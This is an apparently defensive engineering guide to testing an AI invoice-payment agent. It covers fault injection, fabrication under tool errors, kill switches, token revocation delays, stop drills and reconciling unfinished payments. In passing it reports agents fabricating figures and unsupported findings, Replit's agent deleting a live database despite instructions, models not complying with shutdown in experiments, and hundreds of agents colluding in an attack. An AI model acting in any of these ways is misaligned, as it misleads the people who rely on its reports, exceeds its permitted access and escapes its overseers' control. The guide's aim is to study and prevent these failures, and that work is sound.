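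The way they injected faults casts doubt on that conclusion. The nominal fault rate was 20% of calls. The paper's description has the agent retrying after a fault, but in its pseudocode the injector does the retrying itself. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and if one succeeds, the agent receives a normal reply after a short delay. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability

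0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105.

Only about a tenth of the injected faults reach the agent, so it sees a fault on 2.1% of all calls. A run of 12 calls therefore has a 22% chance of containing a fault the agent can see, compared with 93% if every fault reached it. If the agent retries a call, the injector draws a new random number and the call works about 98% of the time.

If the software Rabanser and colleagues ran matches the pseudocode, the high scores mainly show that a harness with automatic retries hides most short faults. This is useful because many harnesses can retry in this way, but it is weak evidence about what the model does when it receives an error. The agent also received misleading replies (partial, malformed or empty) on only about 0.2% of calls, because timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of the faults. They acknowledge that their test covers only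 a small part of what agents encounter in use.

A firm can avoid this problem by logging each fault where the agent receives it. The firm should also run one set of tests with the harness's automatic retries switched off, to see what the agent does on its own.

### Results when the faults reach the agent

The November 2026 study by Kaynar and colleagues is a harder test. The researchers ran four agents, built on Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, through 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. They sorted the results into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications, in which the agent presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The results below are for five of the nine faults, averaged over the four agents.

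| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reply | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed reply | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial replies caused the most fabrication in every agent. In one run, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial replies is probably too low for replies that were actually cut, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the injector had nothing it could cut.

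The choice of model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%, a difference that a firm would miss if it compared only their success rates, which were 62.9% and 67.6%. In an accounts department, a clerk handles the invoice when the agent reports that it has failed, but a fabrication can send money to the wrong account.

Kraishan's experiment, published a month earlier, supports the same conclusion. The six models treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. The models with a separate reasoning phase changed their plans more often after a fault but noticed fewer problems, and they recovered about as often as the others.

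In Kraishan's test, adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result didn't improve detection. Software outside the model seems more promising. Kaynar and colleagues added a supervisor that uses code to check whether the values in an answer appear in the tools' replies, and a stronger language model to watch the steps. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents often gave a wrong number even after the harness warned them that a reply was suspect. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut these wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The invoice agent's instructions should therefore state that handing an invoice to a clerk is an acceptable result.

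These percentages don't predict how often the invoice agent will fail. Neither study tested GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models may well do better. Kaynar and colleagues also graded answers, whereas the invoice agent changes records and pays money. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in research on agents that run computer networks, where the evidence is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete for making changes.

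### A worked case with outdated bank details

Suppose a supplier changes banks. A clerk confirms the new account by phone and updates the supplier records. But the agent reads a copy of those records that should refresh every night and stopped refreshing last month. The tester reproduces this by having the injector return last month's record at call 3. The invoice shows a new phone number but no bank account, because the supplier expects payment to the account on file.

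| Call | What happens | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The agent opens the invoice and finds the supplier | Nothing has gone wrong yet |
| 3 | A normal-looking reply contains the old account | A version number or date in the reply |
| 4–6 | The order and delivery match, and no earlier payment exists | Nothing |
| 7 | The agent records the invoice against the order | Nothing |
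| 8 | It adds the phone number and sends back the whole record from call 3 | The record has changed since the version the agent read |
| 9 | It creates a payment to the old account | A comparison with the current supplier record |
| 10 | It releases €2,000 | Too late for an instant transfer |
| 11–12 | It marks the order as paid and notifies the supplier | The supplier may notice the missing money |

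The main check belongs at call 9. Before creating a payment, the payment system should fetch the supplier's account number from the current record and hold the payment if it differs from the one in the agent's request. It must not use the copy that the agent read, or it will find the same old number and approve the payment.

Call 8 can defeat this check. The agent sends back the whole record, which replaces the clerk's correct account number with the old one, and the comparison at call 9 then finds no difference. The supplier system should therefore reject any change based on an earlier version of a record. If the firm has already limited the agent to proposing changes to bank details, the overwrite can't happen, but the payment at call 9 is still wrong, so the comparison is still necessary.

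The other controls in the register would probably miss this error because they mostly guard against new accounts. The old account is in the supplier's name, so it passes the bank's name check. It is more than 30 days old, so the cap on payments to new accounts doesn't apply, and the amount is normal. The harm is often small, since the supplier may still own the account or the bank may return the money, but it could be serious if the supplier changed banks because a criminal had gained access to the old account. If 2% of the day's invoices come from suppliers that have changed banks since the last refresh, eight payments worth €16,000 go to old accounts each day.

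The firm shouldn't rely on the agent to notice when a connected system's reply is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models received plausible but wrong replies from three kinds of tool. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the wrong replies from each kind of tool, including 68.0% of those from web search, and they rarely warned the user. If the reply at call 3 has no date, the invoice agent has even less information to help it spot a problem.

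The test passes if no payment goes out, the current supplier record stays unchanged and a clerk receives the invoice with both account numbers. Testers should run the test once with the check at call 9 on and once with it off, so they can tell whether the agent or the payment system prevented the error.

### Finding the first step that went wrong

When a test like this fails, someone has to work out where the error began. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes recording each run as a series of steps that software can check. The record of each step contains the action, the reply, the source of each piece of information and the result of any rules that apply.

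They call these rules contracts, and a program can check whether each one was met. Some cover a single step, such as allowing an agent to use only the tools on its permitted list. Others cover a sequence of steps, such as requiring a check shortly before any action that changes another system. An investigator can start from the first broken rule.

In the bank-details case, a rule that the payment account must match the current supplier record would first be broken at call 9 (provided call 8 hasn't overwritten the record). The error began at call 3, so the first broken rule can come six calls after the first wrong step. An investigator can use the record of sources to trace the account number in the payment back to the reply at call 3. To flag call 3 directly, the firm would need a rule about the age or version of the supplier record.

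Paduraru and colleagues also define a fault as contained if the system detects it within a set number of steps, takes corrective action within another set number, and produces a final result that satisfies the rules. For a fault at call 3, the invoice firm would have to set these limits so that the correction comes before call 10.

After a failure, the software saves the tools' replies, the timing of the faults and the random seed so that testers can repeat the run after a fix. The repeat may not be exact if the model runs on a supplier's servers. Kraishan, for example, could not set the random seed for the models in that study. The framework is still a proposal, with definitions and an evaluation plan but no experimental results yet, so a firm can use the method without assuming that it catches most errors.

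### When a correct result hides a bad sequence

Suppose the request for supplier records times out at call 3 and the agent takes the account number from the invoice instead. The number happens to be right, so the supplier receives €2,000, every final record is correct, and a test that checks only those records passes. The next day the agent does the same with a forged invoice and pays a criminal.

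Gupta's benchmark would count the first run as a success, since it compares only the final records with the required ones. Paduraru and colleagues count failed tasks and broken rules separately, which works better here. The firm should fail the run in which the agent copied the number from the invoice, because the agent broke a rule, even though it finished the task. If an agent hands the invoice to a clerk after three timeouts, the run should pass because the agent followed the rules, although the task is unfinished.

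Agents can also use a substitute source without saying so. *AgentAbstain* describes a task in which Gemini 3 Flash had no suitable tool for checking whether a payment schedule existed. The agent used a tool that returned only information about exemptions, then reported that there was no sign of a schedule. It had no evidence for that statement, even if no schedule existed.

A repeated effect can also disappear from the final records. If the agent creates the same payment twice and then cancels one, the payment list looks correct at the end of the run, even though two payments were ready for release for a few seconds. Testers will see this only if they record every effect as it happens and read that record in order.

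## Building and testing the kill switch

Even many fault tests will miss some of the ways the invoice agent can fail, so the firm also needs to be able to stop it in the middle of a payment run. If eight payments are already waiting in the payment system, they may still go out after the agent's software has halted. The firm therefore has to test its kill switch and check the connected systems to see whether the agent's effects have stopped.

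### Where a firm can stop an agent

A powerful AI system can't be switched off at a single point because it runs across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An accounts department's invoice agent is much smaller, but it also depends on several systems, and staff can interrupt it at six points. The times below are rough estimates.

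| Stop | What it stops | What it misses | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop | Further requests, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't | The next call to the model, or never |
| Halt the harness | The loop, and so new tool calls | Requests already sent, other copies of the agent, automatic restarts | Seconds |
| Refuse tool calls at a gateway | Every call that passes through the gateway | Calls by another route, requests already let through | Seconds |
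| Revoke credentials | New logins first, existing access later | Other logins the agent can use, queued work | Seconds to hours |
| Cut network access | Traffic between the agent and other systems | Queues and scheduled jobs inside those systems | Seconds to minutes |
| Cut access to the model | New decisions | Tool calls the model has already requested | Seconds |

A gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through, and it refuses calls the firm's rules don't allow. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends putting agents in a "box", a strict, predictable layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. The gateway is probably the best place for the invoice agent's main stop. It can refuse the six calls that change something and still allow the six that only read, so staff can watch what the agent tries to do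 next.

A kill switch in the gateway protects the firm only if the agent has no other way to reach the four systems. The firm can store the systems' logins in the gateway and never give them to the agent. A call that bypasses the gateway then arrives without a valid login and fails.

Halting the harness is quick, but it can lose information. If the harness shuts down after sending the request to release a payment but before recording the reply, the agent's records will not show whether the money went out. Cutting the network may also cut off the logs and the screen staff use to control the agent. Some firewall rules block only new connections, so an existing connection to the payment system could stay open.

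Cutting access to the model may not stop the agent immediately. The model may have requested several tool calls at once, and the harness can carry them out without calling the model again. Some harnesses also switch to a backup model when the first one stops responding. Cutting access also stops the customer service department's work if it uses the same model account.

The person who can operate a stop may not own the agent, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At the invoice firm, IT runs the gateway and the network, the treasury controls the payments login, and an outside company controls the model. The written procedure should therefore list who operates each stop and how to reach them.

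The firm should have at least two stops that don't share a component. If both the gateway and the payments login rely on the same sign-in service, an outage there could disable both stops. A good pair is the gateway and an account block inside the payment system, with a separate administrator login for each.

### Why the stop must not depend on the agent

A stop instruction is text that the harness adds to the model's context, where it competes with the original goal, hundreds of earlier messages and perhaps an instruction hidden in an invoice. The model usually stops, but nothing forces it to. If the harness is running a tool call, the model doesn't receive the stop instruction until that call ends.

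In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database. He said he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is a better safeguard than a more emphatic instruction, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it.

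Permissions also mattered in an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in December 2025. News reports linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon attributes it to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily) and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, but it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

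In some laboratory experiments, models have not complied with instructions to shut down. A firm can build a kill switch without knowing why, because a bank would receive the same payment request whether the model misread the instruction, lost track of it or acted against it.

AWS chief executive Matt Garman wants engineers to build systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). Microsoft took this approach with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running. The company moved control out of the model and into the software around it (Jaloza, 2026, *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*).

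A stop outside the agent can still fail if the agent has permission to reverse it. IT Brew asks whether an agent that has escaped other limits could also turn off its kill switch. A tester can check the obvious routes by logging in with the agent's credentials and confirming that they can't edit the gateway's rules, unblock the agent's account or start a new copy of the agent.

The firm can still tell the agent to stop, as long as it first blocks the agent from making changes. The agent might then produce a useful list of the invoices it was working on, but staff will have to check it against the connected systems.

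### How long access lasts after revocation

The action register lists "block its payments login" as the way to stop a payment. How quickly this works depends on how the payment system checks logins.

When an agent logs in, an identity service typically issues an access token, a piece of signed data that other systems accept as proof of the agent's permissions. Many systems verify the token's signature and expiry time themselves, without checking with the identity service whether the account has been disabled. Disabling the account prevents the agent from getting a new token, but the old one may keep working until it expires.

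Microsoft describes this delay in its documentation for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams. Tokens generally last an hour, so Azure DevOps could take up to an hour to respond after someone deleted an account. Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service signals a connected system to stop accepting a user's tokens. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, announced that all Azure DevOps customers would have it by mid-December 2025. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

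Agents get less of this protection than people do. For software identities, the faster method covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Microsoft 365 mail, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. It doesn't cover managed identities, the logins that Microsoft's cloud creates and manages for software running there. The agent's software must also declare that it supports the feature. Without the faster method, a token normally lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026). An invoice agent with a single Microsoft identity could therefore lose access to its mail within minutes but keep access to a payment system for more than an hour.

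In AWS, by contrast, nobody can revoke temporary credentials before they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. Staff can therefore remove all the credentials' permissions instead.

This matters because the credentials can last a long time. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a range of 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. For people who assume a role, AWS's security blog gives a default of one hour and a maximum of 12. A 12-hour credential would outlast the 200-minute payment run, so waiting for it to expire would not stop the run. A change to permissions may take a few minutes to reach every system.

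AWS also lets an administrator revoke all current sessions of a role. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this affects everyone who uses the role, but not anyone who takes on the role again afterwards. Staff who share a role with the agent therefore lose access too. If the harness restarts automatically and logs in again, it gets working credentials, and the agent can continue. To prevent this, the administrator also has to remove the agent's right to take on the role.

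Short-lived credentials limit the delay without requiring a special revocation feature. Microsoft found that shorter token lifetimes made its services less pleasant and less reliable for human users and didn't eliminate the risk. Logging in again doesn't inconvenience an agent, but a failed renewal could halt a payment run halfway through. With 15-minute tokens, the invoice agent would need at least 14 a day, which seems reasonable for a much shorter worst-case delay.

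The firm can easily measure the delay in its own systems. A tester logs in as the agent, has the account disabled, and then sends a harmless read request every ten seconds until the system refuses it. The tester should repeat this for all four systems, because they may check logins in different ways.

### Calculating the exposure

Exposure is the number or value of wrong effects that can occur between the first error and the last effect after a stop. For payments, a simple estimate is

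payments = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) + queued payments.

Suppose a fault makes every payment wrong. Staff need 10 minutes to notice and 5 to decide on a stop, which takes effect 2 minutes later. At two payments a minute, 34 go out in those 17 minutes. Another 8 waiting in the payment system also go out, for a total of 42 payments worth €84,000.

If the stop relies on revoking a token that remains valid for another hour, the last stage takes 60 minutes instead of 2, and the total rises to 158 payments worth €316,000.

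| How the stop takes effect | Time for this stage | Payments sent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses further calls | 2 minutes | 42 | €84,000 |
| Fast revocation works, but at its slowest | 15 minutes | 68 | €136,000 |
| A one-hour token expires | 60 minutes | 158 | €316,000 |
| A 90-minute token expires | 90 minutes | 218 | €436,000 |

The figures for expiring tokens are worst cases, because the agent may have received its token some time before the stop. If staff revoke access at a random point in the life of a one-hour token, the token stays valid for another 30 minutes on average, and 98 payments worth €196,000 go out in that time. The register's cap of €300,000 an hour doesn't help because the agent's normal payments stay below it.

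Breaking down the total also shows which improvement would help most. With the gateway, 20 of the 42 payments go out before anyone notices the fault, 10 while staff decide, 4 while the stop takes effect and 8 from the queue. An instant stop would prevent only 4 payments, so the firm should work on detection first. With the one-hour token, 120 of the 158 payments go out while staff wait for it to expire, and better detection would help little until the firm shortens that wait.

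Letting clerks stop the agent without a manager's approval speeds up the decision, and a default can speed it up further. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to Gulf News. Work therefore stops even if nobody answers. But 30 minutes is too long for the invoice agent. If staff took that long to decide, 92 payments worth €184,000 would go out even with the gateway. The firm could keep the default but allow only 5 minutes.

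OpenAI doesn't regard its rule as final either. It told members of Congress on 2 September that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*).

### Running a stop drill

A stop drill replaces the estimates in this calculation with measured times. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a similar exercise, a "stand-down drill", before an organisation gives an agent any access to its systems. The organisation tells the agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach those systems.

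The firm should first run the agent at full load, two payments a minute, on the test copies of its four systems, because queues and delays may not appear when the agent handles one invoice at a time. Someone then triggers the stop without warning the people who run the agent. If warned, they might clear the queue or have the control screen open already, and the results would not show how well they handle an unexpected stop.

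The agent may respond differently depending on what it is doing, so the drill should cover at least four situations.

| Situation | How to create it | Sign of a failed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Stop the agent between two payment runs | The next run starts on schedule |
| Mid-call | Delay the reply to the request that releases a payment, then stop the agent | The harness sends the request again |
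| Work queued | Let eight payments build up in the payment system, then stop the agent | Payments leave after staff have declared the stop complete |
| Subordinate agents running | Divide the invoices among three subordinate agents, then stop the main one | A subordinate agent continues to pay |

In the mid-call test, a tester is unlikely to press the button while the agent is releasing a payment, because the agent makes 12 calls in 30 seconds, or one every 2.5 seconds on average. The fault injector from the earlier tests can delay the payment system's reply by 20 seconds, which gives the tester plenty of time to press the button during the call.

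After the stop, testers should check the connected systems. The agent's dashboard may show no activity only because the harness has stopped reporting, and Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can mislead staff while connected services still process earlier instructions. In the payment system, testers should find the last payment request accepted and the last payment sent, with the exact times. They should also check the supplier records, the purchasing system and the outgoing mail for changes made after the stop.

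Testers should then wait to see whether anything restarts the agent. Many servers run a program that restarts crashed software, and it may treat the stopped harness as a crash. A work scheduler may reassign an unfinished invoice to another copy of the agent. At the invoice firm, the job that resends unconfirmed payments runs at 18:00, so a drill that begins at 11:00 shouldn't end until that job has run. New logins by the agent after the stop also suggest that it has restarted.

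The drill should also cover a failure of the usual control console. Testers can block access to it and ask the clerk on duty to stop the agent another way. The clerk might need a second administrator login, the bank's phone number and a copy of the procedure that doesn't depend on the same network. The drill should preferably take place while the engineer who knows the procedure best is away, so that the firm finds out whether anyone else can stop the agent.

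These drills begin when someone triggers the stop, so they measure how fast it takes effect but not how fast people respond to a fault. To measure the response, testers can make the test payment system issue duplicate payments without telling the staff on duty, who should treat the alerts as real. The observer records when the first wrong payment is made, when someone notices, when the order to stop is given and when the last effect occurs in any connected system. The three intervals between these times are the delays in the exposure formula.

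A few successful drills are weak evidence that a kill switch is reliable. Testing four situations, each with and without the console, takes eight drills. A kill switch that fails 31% of the time would still pass all eight about 5% of the time (0.69^8 = 0.051). Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more at the same level of confidence would take 59 comparable drills in a row without a failure. Software can run that many on the test copies overnight, but drills that involve staff will remain rare.

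The test copies can't reveal a mistake in the live settings, such as a gateway rule that someone added only to the test version. The firm therefore also needs a smaller drill on the live systems. It could use the last 20 payments of the day, all to suppliers whose details a clerk has just checked, with the treasurer present and the bank informed. The firm should repeat the drill after any change to the harness, gateway or credentials, since each change can open a route the previous drill didn't cover.

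### Drilling groups of agents together

About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an investigation by the nonprofit METR. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary invoice agent will behave. But it shows that testing agents individually can miss what they do as a group.

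Errors can continue after one agent in a group is stopped, even if no agent breaks a rule. Suppose a main agent divides the day's invoices among three subordinate agents. When staff stop one of them, the main agent may detect that the stopped agent's invoices are late and reassign them to the other two. If the fault is in the supplier records, those two agents will make the same wrong payments. Testing the stop on each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

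So the drill has to run the whole group at normal load and stop it with one action. Testers can list every identity that made a tool call in the ten minutes before the stop and check that none makes another change afterwards. This works only if each agent has its own identity. AWS announced a service in December 2026 that gives every agent and subordinate agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). With separate identities, staff can also stop one agent without affecting the others, provided its work doesn't move to them.

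### Whether stops are too disruptive

A kill switch also interrupts work that was going well. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, describes large organisations that run thousands of connected models, agents and services. Shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent itself. The executive recommends being able to revoke a single agent's access to a specific system.

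In their analysis for CSET, Feldgoise and colleagues observe that an intervention can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and that broader interventions tend to cause more disruption. They suggest looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, but add that a serious incident may justify a broader one. Stopping an agent that has escaped its environment unnoticed might require several interventions at once.

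The narrowest useful stop for the invoice agent would block only its requests to release payments. The agent could keep recording invoices and creating payments, and a clerk could release the valid payments later. This would be enough if the agent were paying invoices twice, but not if it were overwriting bank details, because it would keep damaging the supplier records.

The firm's rule is to stop first and investigate afterwards, so staff should begin by blocking all six of the agent's calls that make changes, then restore some once they understand the problem. Blocking these calls doesn't require any other service in the firm to stop, and the invoices can wait an hour. An agent that dispatches ambulances or keeps a factory cool would need a different default, since stopping it could be more dangerous than letting it make a mistake.

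The security company Check Point worries that people will find ways around controls that interrupt their work too often. According to the Finnish technology magazine ETN, Check Point would automatically stop an agent that an attacker has taken over, but steer one that merely pursues its task too persistently. Software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative.

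In Check Point's experiments, steering agents towards an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without security controls. Check Point sells security products and ran these experiments in a research setting. Steering could reduce the number of stops, but only if the software can recognise a wrong payment.

### Whether stops come too late

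In his essay of 23 November, Garman compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while the main brakes and steering keep them safe on every journey. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports the comparison, along with his advice to monitor agents continuously and stress-test their controls. AWS sells tools for controlling agents, so this emphasis suits its business. But Garman doesn't propose removing the kill switch, and a company that never uses its kill switch won't find out that it has failed until an emergency unless it tests it.

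He also writes that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Many firms split powers among their clerks, and splitting the invoice agent's powers in the same way would prevent some wrong payments that even a very fast stop would only limit.

The ThoughtSpot executive argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two of the year's other incidents. In one, Anthropic's models reached live systems during misconfigured tests, and in the other, more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded to RubyGems, a library of shared software. That may be true of the first harmful action in each case, but a kill switch can still reduce the number of actions that follow. Knight Capital's losses were so large because its faulty trading continued for 45 minutes.

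Automatic triggers partly address the objection. The register's rule stops the agent after three refused payments in an hour, and an average of 12 wrong payments go out before that happens. If the gateway then blocks the agent at once, the 8 payments already queued still go out, bringing the total to 20, or €40,000. This is less than half the €84,000 that would go out with a manual stop. A payment system that can also freeze its queue would cut the total to €24,000. With this trigger, the firm would have to accept nearly two needless stops a week.

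Other signals could trigger a stop. A security specialist quoted by IT Brew suggests watching the gateway for sudden increases in calls, unusually large data requests and repeated refusals.

None of these signals would appear in the earlier case, where the agent pays suppliers at old bank accounts. It makes the usual number of calls, and the bank accepts the payments. If eight such payments go out each day and a supplier complains after ten working days, the firm has already sent 80 payments, worth €160,000, to old accounts. Cutting the stop's last stage from 60 minutes to 2 would prevent about two more payments, while the account comparison at call 9 could prevent all 80.

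## Settling actions left unfinished by a stop

A working kill switch prevents new effects, but it can leave some actions half finished. An action is in flight if its result is still unknown when the agent stops.

Suppose staff stop the invoice agent at 11:00 because of an alert that turns out to be false. Eight payments of €2,000 each, all for valid invoices, are waiting in the payment system. Staff freeze its queue a little later, when the bank has already carried out five payments and two are still waiting. The connection dropped while the payment system was sending the eighth, so no confirmation came back. The agent's own record lists all eight as released but shows no results, so staff who look only there can't tell which were paid.

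| Guess | What staff do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No payment went out | Resend all eight | At least five suppliers receive €2,000 twice, which costs €10,000, or €12,000 if the last payment also went out |
| Every payment went out | Mark all eight orders as paid | At least two suppliers, perhaps three, get nothing |
| It is safest to undo everything | Ask all eight suppliers to return the money | At least two suppliers get a request to return money they never received |

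*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses an unconfirmed invoice payment to illustrate the same three mistakes. It explains that when databases share a transaction and one loses contact, they run a recovery procedure that settles the outcome. An outside company's tool runs no such procedure with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to check it, such as a status lookup, or a safe way to repeat the request.

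The standard MCP labels help little here. They include a yes-or-no hint about whether repeating a call is safe, but nothing about looking up an earlier call's status or reversing it. In a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on public servers, Trofimov and Novikov found that 26% had no labels.

### Four safeguards with different purposes

A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order as paid is usually idempotent, because the order is already marked when the second request arrives. Sending a payment is not, so payment companies make it idempotent with an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result whenever the key arrives again. If the same key arrives with different payment details, Stripe returns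 an error.

Stripe may remove keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeated request as new. Adyen, another payment company, keeps keys for at least seven days but doesn't check them across its regional endpoints. If the agent stops on Friday morning and a clerk resends a payment with the original key on Monday, Stripe could pay the supplier twice, while Adyen would recognize the repeat if it went to the same region.

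The next safeguard is an intent log, a record of the actions the harness intends to take. The harness logs each action before it sends the request and adds the result afterwards. The log must be on storage that survives a crash. After a stop, every entry without a result is an in-flight action. Staff then know which actions to check, but they still have to find out which ones happened.

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's record with the connected system's record to find out which actions took effect. The only thing it changes in either system is the note of what happened.

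Compensation is a new action that offsets an old one. The idea comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones so that it wouldn't hold up other work. The database guarantees either that the whole series finishes or that compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. At the invoice firm, a compensating action might reverse an entry in the purchasing system or ask a supplier to return a payment. The original payment stays in the bank's history, along with the return.

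Compensation can also fail. Microsoft advises making the compensating steps idempotent so that software can repeat them safely, and warns that sometimes only a person can repair the damage. *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a reference on connecting business software, recommends leaving the action that is hardest to reverse until last. The invoice agent can't fully follow this advice, since it has to release the payment before it can mark the order as paid or notify the supplier. Once it has released the payment, finishing those two steps is usually easier than getting the money back.

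### The order of work after a stop

The intent log and the keys have to exist before anyone stops the agent. The full sequence is:

1. The harness gives each action a unique reference and writes both in the intent log.
2. It sends the request with that reference as the idempotency key.
3. After a stop, staff also suspend scheduled jobs that could act on unfinished work, such as the one that resends unconfirmed payments at 18:00.
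4. Staff or software look up every entry without a result in the connected system, and mark it as done, not done or unknown.
5. They send the missing actions again with their original references, if those actions are still wanted.
6. They compensate for any effects that shouldn't have happened.
7. The agent restarts once every entry has a result or a named person is dealing with it.

Step 5 must reuse the original reference, because the connected system would treat a request with a new one as unrelated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to restarted work, requiring the second attempt to carry the key of the first.

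Reconciliation comes before compensation because a refund for a payment that never happened is a new error. The outcome of a compensation should be recorded only after the attempt. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, tested this on a system that installs software updates. Their version tried to reverse a failed update before recording the outcome. The record matched the running software in all 600 trials with an injected failure, compared with 200 of 600 for a version that could leave a half-finished update running. Installing software is very different from paying invoices, but a clerk can make the same mistake by recording money as returned when the firm has only asked for it.

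### Settling the eight payments

Each of the eight payments has its own reference, which staff can look up in the payment system and at the bank.

| Payments | Payment system | Bank | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Sent | Executed | Paid | Mark the orders as paid |
| 6–7 | Still in the queue | No entry | Not paid | Release them with the same references |
| 8 | Sent, no reply | No entry | Unknown | Wait |

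This settles seven payments in a few minutes. The firm knows that payments 6 and 7 never went out because both are still in its frozen queue. A missing bank entry alone wouldn't prove this, because payment 8 has no bank entry either, yet its request has left the firm and may still reach the bank.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once. A request that gets no reply may be lost or delayed, and until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. Any rule that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough, and the action will happen twice.

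The exception is when the firm knows the longest possible delay. If a request times out at time t₀, can take effect at most Δ later, and needs a further λ to appear in the bank's list, then a missing entry is proof only after

t₀ + Δ + λ.

Suppose payment 8 timed out at 11:02, the bank guarantees to execute or discard a request within 30 minutes, and its list is at most five minutes out of date. Staff can then safely resend at 11:37 if the payment isn't on the list. Without the guarantee, they can't know when it is safe to resend. The ten-second limit on instant payments doesn't provide one, because it doesn't cover a request stuck between the firm and its bank.

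Li also measured how often agents get this wrong, using nine recent models and simulated services for billing, mail and other work. The six strongest models almost always checked before resending. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had already happened and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent. In 123 runs, an agent waited at least a minute and then resent the request. The action happened twice in all of them, nearly always because the agent had checked a list that was slow to update.

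Waiting longer helped, but not enough when delays varied widely. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs. Keys worked better than waiting. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 late requests that an agent resent with the original key caused a duplicate.

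So staff can resend payment 8 immediately if the bank promises to execute each reference only once. They should get this promise in writing before they need it, because a transfer reference is not necessarily an idempotency key, and a bank may execute two transfers with the same reference. Without that promise, payment 8 waits until the bank confirms that it has executed the payment or never will. One supplier gets €2,000 a few hours late, which is a much smaller problem than recovering a duplicate payment.

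If the alert had been real and all eight payments were wrong, staff would work from the same table, but they would cancel payments 6 and 7, ask for the first five back, and ask the bank to block payment 8. They still shouldn't ask the recipient of payment 8 to return the money until they know it went out.

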